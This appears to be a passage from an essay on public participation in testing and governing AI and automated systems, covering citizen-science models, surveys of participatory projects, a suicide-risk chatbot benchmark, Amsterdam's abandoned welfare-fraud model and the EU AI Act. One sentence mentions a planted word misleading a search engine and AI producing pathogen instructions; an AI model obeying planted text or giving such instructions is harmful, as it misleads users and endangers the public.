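A right to a say is most plausible for people who can't leave. A parent in Allegheny County can't take her family's case elsewhere, but a chatbot user can usually switch to another one. The moral argument is therefore strongest for people subject to a system's decisions, even though they tend to know least about the system. Users have the strongest claim to be involved because of what they know.

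An official might argue that everyone already has a say because voters elect the government that runs the system. This argument is serious because taxpayers and other claimants have interests too. It is weaker for small groups that a majority can safely ignore, and weakest for prisoners, since nearly every American state bars people from voting while they are in prison for a serious crime.

### Three degrees of involvement

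Matias and Price divide public involvement into contributory, co-created and participatory-governance models, adapted from citizen science. In a contributory project, researchers typically design the study and the public supplies data or labour, for example by sorting photographs of galaxies. In a co-created project, members of the public also help design the study and interpret the results. In participatory governance, the public also has a say in decisions about the system itself, such as whether to use it and what standard it must meet.

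Projects do not always fit one model. The volunteers who sorted the Chicago police complaints mostly contributed labour, but they also raised a new question by drawing attention to the missing-person reports. Matias and Price count the reanalysis of the Allegheny screening tool as co-created, although it is unclear what the affected families decided.

More involvement isn't always better. Delgado and colleagues, whose scale runs from consulting people to letting them own the project, say that ownership need not always be the goal. A contributory project may be enough to find out whether a chatbot gives worse answers in Spanish. But if people have a right to a say in whether their county scores them, the county can't satisfy that right by asking them to label data.

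### What Booth and Harriot wanted back

A convict criminologist with a university post chooses her own research questions, decides what the answers mean and publishes under her own name, and nobody in the prison service can edit her conclusions. Irwin did not need a prison governor's approval to tell sociologists that they had misunderstood the inmate code. Such researchers still depend on funders and referees, and on the authorities for access to prisons, as Honeywell found.

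Someone a developer recruits to test a chatbot is in a very different position. The company usually chooses the questions and the rating scale, keeps the results, and can decide not to publish them. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* warns that participants may feel compelled to support whatever the company suggests, or may not share criticism candidly. Testers have far less to fear than Kropotkin's prisoners did, but a company that pays people and hopes to invite them back should still expect them to soften some of their criticism.

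Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people for *Going public*, including nine practitioners at AI companies, about public participation. They concluded that participation gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies, which had no incentive to be open about their use of it. Practice may have improved since the interviews ended in January 2023, as consultations have become more common.

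Booth and Harriot similarly complain that academics extracted their knowledge and turned it into anonymous quotations. According to Earle and colleagues, the two women also say that universities gained from the work and gave little back. Prisoners who contribute to a study rarely see the results. Booth and Harriot ask where the research is that people like them wrote, or at least co-wrote with academics.

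An anonymous quotation may be accurate and still be unfair to the speaker, who gets no credit and no chance to object to the paragraph around it. If the researchers have misunderstood her, the research suffers too. Co-authorship would address both problems, but not everyone wants it. A claimant who criticises the agency that pays her may prefer to remain anonymous, so researchers should let her choose.

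Harriot has since done some of what she asked for. *Co-creating prisons knowledge inspired by collective autoethnography* lists her, as Head of Prisoner Engagement at the Prison Reform Trust, alongside two academics and a woman who works for a national charity.

Some people affected by automated systems have gathered evidence without waiting to be invited. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Participatory AI Research Network* (2026) describes Turkopticon, which began as a browser plugin that let workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, share ratings of the people offering jobs. The workers needed the ratings to decide which jobs to take, and over time the data also helped them and researchers understand the platform. This is closer to convict criminology than most company workshops are, because the workers collected evidence for their own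 purposes and did not have to persuade Amazon that the question was interesting.

### Eighty projects, and another 131

To find out how much say participants usually get, Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research articles that reported using participatory methods to design AI. All 80 projects let people influence the user interface. Only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them comment on matters such as which information the model used or where to set its decision thresholds. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 projects. Only three projects kept community members involved throughout.

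No project let participants decide against using AI. This is partly because of how the team found its articles. If residents had persuaded a council to abandon a planned system, nobody would have written an article about designing it. Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that these were "AI projects" from the start. The figures for scope and thresholds are harder to explain this way, and they support the complaint in *AI From the Margins (AIM)* that communities usually arrive after someone else has defined success.

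*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) seems to contradict this. Its atlas of 131 participatory AI projects includes 39 led by communities, 26 that used co-design and 22 classed as participatory governance, but only six public consultations. People took part in formulating the problem in 85 projects and in evaluation in 57.

The two counts differ mainly because they used different inclusion criteria. Mushkani included a project only if public documents showed a way for participants to influence decisions, and excluded user testing that gave them no such influence. Most of the projects that Delgado's team found might therefore not have qualified. Mushkani also searched mainly in English and German, and he warns against treating the atlas as a census. It can show that communities sometimes lead AI projects, but not how often. Evaluation is listed as a stage for 57 projects, but only six are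 participatory audits.

Mushkani also proposes that any record of participation should state at least the stage at which people took part, who they were, which decisions they influenced, and how their input led to those decisions. A reader could check a developer's announcement against the same list. "We consulted 200 members of the public" covers only who took part, and only vaguely.

### A safety test for suicidal users

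VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, is a good example of consultation. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the mental health company Spring Health developed and checked it. One AI model plays a distressed user, a chatbot replies, and another model judges whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and was clear about the limits of AI.

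People who had experienced mental health problems or suicidal thoughts commented on these criteria through surveys and meetings, as did clinicians, researchers, regulators and AI developers. The development team combined the comments with existing research, clinical guidelines and advice from professional and advocacy groups. Six clinicians, all Spring Health employees, then set the standard for marking. Three of them rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and the AI judge passed if its ratings matched theirs.

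The clinicians agreed with one another fairly well, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed far more than the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers for Jafari and colleagues, probably in part because Spring Health's clinicians had a form with 30 specific items. They may also share some habits from working for the same company. The AI judge scored 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus.

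Even good agreement doesn't show that the criteria are right. For example, a chatbot loses marks for not reminding the user that it is an AI. Some people in crisis might find the reminder helpful, but others might take it as a sign that they had said too much. The clinicians also gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were. People who have been suicidal might be better judges of this, because clinicians mostly meet patients who have already sought help, while a chatbot may be talking to someone who has told nobody else.

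There are good reasons not to let such people overrule the clinicians. A person in crisis may prefer a chatbot that never mentions suicide, even if a direct question would make them safer. But Spring Health could ask people with this experience to rate the same conversations, give them the support it gave its clinicians, and publish where the two groups disagreed. Spring Health would lose little by doing this, even if the groups rarely disagreed.

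MindBench, another project that evaluates AI for mental health, gives people with a history of mental illness a larger role. According to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, they can volunteer to rate models and can also help shape the project's overall direction. In Matias and Price's terms, rating models is contributory, while shaping the direction is closer to co-creation.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

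Amsterdam went further than most governments to consult the people its system would affect. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for further review for fraud or error. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported that the city had excluded nationality and gender from the model's inputs and tested it for bias. They reported that the city had also presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and people who represent them. The council's members distrusted the plan from the start and objected before the pilot.

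The city went ahead anyway. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others, so its developers adjusted the training data. When the city tried it on real applications in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned it later that year.

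The case is weak evidence that benefit recipients know things analysts don't. The council's members expected discrimination, but there is no sign that they predicted discrimination against Dutch nationals, which emerged only in a pilot.

The Smart Check pilot is much better evidence that the right to a say is separate from the question of accuracy. Part of the council's objection was to treating people who ask for help as potential fraudsters, and a more accurate model would not have resolved that. If the pilot had gone well, the city would presumably have used Smart Check over the objections of the people it scored, and no test result could have shown whether that was fair to them.

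The city eventually stopped the pilot because of its own measurements; the council's opposition had not been enough. The city's elected leaders could reasonably say that they, unlike the council, answered to all of Amsterdam. But they could have given the council more than an advisory role but less than a veto, such as the power to delay the pilot until the city had publicly answered each objection.

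### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act mostly encourages, rather than requires, involving the people a system affects. Some accounts overstate what it demands. For example, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, states that the Act "requires stakeholder involvement".

Article 27 comes closest to imposing a duty to consult affected people. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain banks and insurers will have to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify the groups it is likely to affect and the specific risks to them, and set out what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The Article doesn't require them to consult those groups.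 An explanatory passage at the start of the Act, which is not binding on its own, says that they "could" involve representatives of affected people where appropriate. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a duty to involve such representatives as far as possible, but it was dropped during negotiations.

Other parts of the Act require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and allow people to ask for an explanation of certain decisions. The Act also encourages voluntary codes of conduct that promote participation in design. Most ordinary chatbots fall outside the high-risk category, so their developers don't have to carry out the Article 27 assessment.

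Amsterdam therefore consulted more widely about Smart Check than the AI Act would have required. Dutch welfare law goes further than the Act by requiring every municipality to let benefit recipients or their representatives advise on how it carries out the welfare law. An advantage of this general duty over one written for AI is that recipients can comment on the decision to look for fraud as well as on the software.

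### Cost, delay and unpaid work

Participants' fees may be the smallest part of the cost of participation. Paying twenty claimants £20 an hour for ten hours would cost £4,000, but staff time, travel and translation can cost much more. *To be truly participative* describes a crisis-reporting system in Malawi for which such costs exceed a typical AI development budget. The essay calls these costs an investment that reduces the risk of failure, which may be true, but it gives no figures for how often participation prevents failure.

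The health research also doesn't show whether the money is well spent. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of AI tools that advise clinicians, found that most studies understood participation in practical terms such as usability testing. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools* found that few studies of cancer care checked whether participation had changed fairness, transparency or accountability.

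The objection that participation costs too much applies mainly to the argument from knowledge, which depends on whether participation is worth its cost. A right to a say depends less on cost. Few people think that saving money on courts would justify convicting someone without a hearing. But rights still have to be funded from limited budgets, and an agency that spends heavily on consultation may have less to spend on benefits.

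Delay can be a more serious problem than expense, because some faults can't wait. If a chatbot is giving suicidal users dangerous advice, its developer should correct it that day and consult people about the correction later. The decision whether to start scoring every welfare applicant in a city is rarely so urgent. Delay also harms people when a new system is better than the process it would replace, since they are left with the old one for longer.

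Developers often respond to these pressures by involving people less. One practitioner told Delgado and colleagues, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. People can report a fault in two hours, but they need far longer to decide what a system is for. The meeting can also be worse than nothing if the company later presents it as the community's approval.

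Matias and Price accept that contributory projects raise concerns about consent and labour, though they think people can supply reliable data when they find the task meaningful. Unpaid work is harder to justify when people are testing a profitable company's product than when they are volunteering for a charity. Paying testers is the obvious remedy, but it may make them less willing to criticise the company, and the money may count as income and reduce a claimant's benefits. An evaluator could partly avoid both problems by paying through an independent organisation and checking the benefit rules beforehand.

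Some people will still say no, and belonging to a group that a system has harmed doesn't oblige them to spend their free time helping to repair it.

### When experts should act alone

*Participatory vs expert evaluation styles* (Sager and Mavrot, 2021) describes a similar choice in evaluating public policies. Expert evaluations emphasise technical and scientific sophistication, while participatory ones involve laypeople and others with a stake in the policy.

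The disagreement dates to the 1920s, when the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that ordinary citizens lack the time and knowledge to judge the details of public affairs. The philosopher John Dewey replied that experts who lose touch with the public no longer know what it needs. As he put it, the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. *Experimental Publics* applies their debate to events at which members of the public try to make AI systems misbehave. It distinguishes feedback used for testing from feedback that is part of a public deliberation.

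Lippmann's argument is convincing for a fair amount of AI testing. Specialists should decide whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, because most people couldn't tell and the answer is dangerous to share. The same goes for hidden weaknesses, such as the one that let the planted word "relevant" mislead the search engine in Glasgow. Hardly anyone disputes what counts as a failure in these cases, and the difficulty is entirely technical.

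Dewey's point that the wearer knows best where the shoe pinches is a better guide when the failure is something people live with, such as a payment that stops or a reply that makes someone's distress worse. But a customer who dislikes the repair can go to another shoemaker, while a welfare claimant can't go to another agency. She therefore needs some power over whether the agency uses the system at all, as well as experts who listen to her, even if she leaves every technical test to them.
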